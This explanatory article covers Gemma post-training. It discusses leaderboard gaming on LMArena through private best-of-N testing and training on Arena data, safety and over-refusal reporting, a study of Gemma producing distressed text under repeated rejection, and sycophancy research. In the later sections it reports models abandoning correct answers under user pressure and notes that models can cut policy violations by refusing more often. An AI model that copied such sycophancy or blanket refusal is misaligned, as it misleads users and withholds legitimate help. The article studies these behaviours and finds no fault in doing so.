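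### The Arena as a target

Developers can use the Arena to choose between versions of a model or to collect training data. It then works like a reward that they can over-optimise. Singh and colleagues examined data from 2 million comparisons between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers were at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site.

#### Private testing

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model and then published only the best. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. The paper counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Most of Google's tests involved Gemini, and only one observed test involved Gemma 3.

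How much this raises a rating is disputed. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best rating by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 versions raised it by about 50. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real Arena, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

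In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. It also pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies agree within their margins of error. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

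The two sides partly measure different things. LMArena's estimate covers luck, which later votes correct for, while Singh and colleagues also count real differences between versions, which persist. LMArena considers this a useful way for developers to find their best model, but the version Arena voters like best may not be the best for other users.

Luck can explain only a little of Gemma 3's 118-point rating lead over Gemma 2. Gemma 3's published margin of error implies a standard error of about 4 points. If Google had tested ten equally good versions and released the highest-rated one, its rating would have been about 7 points too high on average.

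The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply from the Arena, which stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. He objected that this doesn't stop developers from testing dozens of models and releasing whichever scores highest. LMArena has since promised that when a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

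#### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples from the Arena. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged each response against one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Share of Arena data (%) | ArenaHard win rate (%) | MMLU score |
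|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain in the Arena itself. This objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings closely match the Arena's. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, which makes it a poor measure of whether a model has improved at conversation in general.

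The experiment is relevant to Gemma 2, whose training data included prompts, but not answers, collected by the Arena's founders. Old prompts can closely resemble new ones, and 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. But Singh and colleagues did not measure how much such data raised Gemma's rating.

Google's separate human evaluations suggest that Gemma 2 also improved outside the Arena. Raters held conversations based on 500 scenarios, averaging 8.4 user turns, and scored their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.32 for Gemma 1.1 7B to 4.20 for Gemma 2 27B. Even the much smaller Gemma 2 2B scored higher than Gemma 1.1 7B, at 3.64. These gains are consistent with the team's use of a reward model designed for longer conversations, but the new teacher could also have caused them.

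### Safety results

Google's raters also compared the models' responses to safety prompts with GPT-4o's. With ties counted as half a win, Gemma 1.1 7B had a win rate of 42.8%, and the three Gemma 2 models had win rates between 55.0% and 57.8%. Results on public benchmarks were less consistent. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 45.3% for Gemma 1.1 7B to 50.3% for Gemma 2 9B. But average toxicity on ToxiGen also rose, from 29.6 for the smallest Gemma 1.1 model to 48.3 for the smallest Gemma 2 model.

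The reports describe how often the models violate Google's own safety policies but don't give rates. The team calls Gemma 2's violation rate "significantly lower" and Gemma 3's "significantly low overall", and reports "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 4. It also says Gemma 4 rarely refuses without good reason, but gives no figure. A model can reduce violations by refusing more often, so outsiders need the rates of both violations and unjustified refusals to judge whether safety training improved the model or only made it more cautious.

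### Responses that express distress

The most detailed evidence of a side effect comes from Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each response from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration, despair or self-criticism, with 5 or more counted as high. The scores describe the text, and the study doesn't settle whether any internal state lies behind it.

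After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained a high-scoring response, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Some responses turned into capital letters and rows of sad faces.

#### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

Base models aren't trained to hold conversations, so Soligo and colleagues had them continue partly written responses. They took 20 high-scoring responses from Gemma, cut them off near the beginning or where emotional language first appeared, and had Claude reword them to remove Gemma's style. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations of every excerpt.

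The three base models behaved similarly. Post-training then made such language more common in Gemma and less common in the other two. When number-puzzle responses were still neutral at the point where they were cut off, 6% of instruction-tuned Gemma's continuations scored high, compared with 2% for its base model and none for instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

This points to post-training as a source of the problem, but the test is less decisive than the 70% figure suggests. The gap between 6% and 2% is small, and the neutral openings came from only ten responses. All the excerpts came from instruction-tuned Gemma, so they may have suited that model even after rewording. The models wrote a single continuation, without the repeated rejection that produced the highest scores.

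#### Distillation or reinforcement learning?

Soligo and colleagues had no access to Google's training details or intermediate checkpoints, and say they can't isolate the cause. Distillation during pre-training seems unlikely to be the cause on its own, because the Gemma 3 base model also learned from a teacher and did not stand out.

Distillation in post-training is a plausible source of Gemma's self-critical responses under pressure. Gemini models also produced such responses, so Gemma could have learned them from a Gemini teacher. But Google may also have used similar preference data or reward models for both families. If labellers liked a brief apology after a mistake, for example, a reward model could have learned to favour apologies, and reinforcement learning could have made them excessive, even with averaged reward models.

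#### A small repair

Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated the behaviour with a brief round of extra training, using DPO on 280 preference pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to the same puzzle. The share of high-scoring responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including ones with no puzzles. Scores for mathematics, science and reasoning did not fall.

Two simpler remedies did worse than DPO. Adding reassuring words to the prompts cut the average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored high. SFT on 650 calm responses did not help. DPO's success shows that preference training can remove the habit, but it does not show that such training created it.

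The repair made the model much less likely to spiral into frustration, but the model often failed to recover once a spiral had begun. When the researchers started the repaired model partway through an extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still scored high, about the same as for the base model.

### Sycophancy and loss of variety

Repeated rejection can also make a model abandon a correct answer, a form of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured this in 13 versions of OLMo, Llama, Tülu, Qwen and Mistral, but not in Gemma. They separated how firmly a model prefers its answer from how far a user's claim shifts that preference.

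Suppose a base model prefers answer A to answer B by 2 units of log odds, and a user's claim for B shifts the balance by 3, so the model changes its answer. After post-training, the model prefers A by 5 units and the same claim shifts the balance by 4. The model now keeps its answer, even though the claim influences it more. Counting only changed answers would wrongly suggest that post-training had made the model less susceptible to the claim.

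Yao and colleagues found that every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, while post-trained versions all gave up their answers more often than their base models did. So Gemma's post-training probably had a similar effect, but the size of the effect could be quite different, as the opposite results for distress in Gemma and OLMo show.

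Post-training can also make a model's responses more alike. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that DPO reduced the variety of stories written by OLMo models much more than SFT did, while later training on verifiable rewards had little further effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3 along three training routes and found that the same method could reduce variety by different amounts, depending on the training data. The OLMo results therefore don't show how much Gemma's post-training reduces variety, because Gemma's methods and data are both different.

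These studies could compare stages because OLMo's developers released checkpoints from each one. With Gemma's pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, outsiders can measure the total change in sycophancy, variety or response length, but can't tell how much each stage contributed. One more checkpoint, saved between distillation and reinforcement learning, would let them test whether Gemma's expressions of distress came from its teacher or its rewards.
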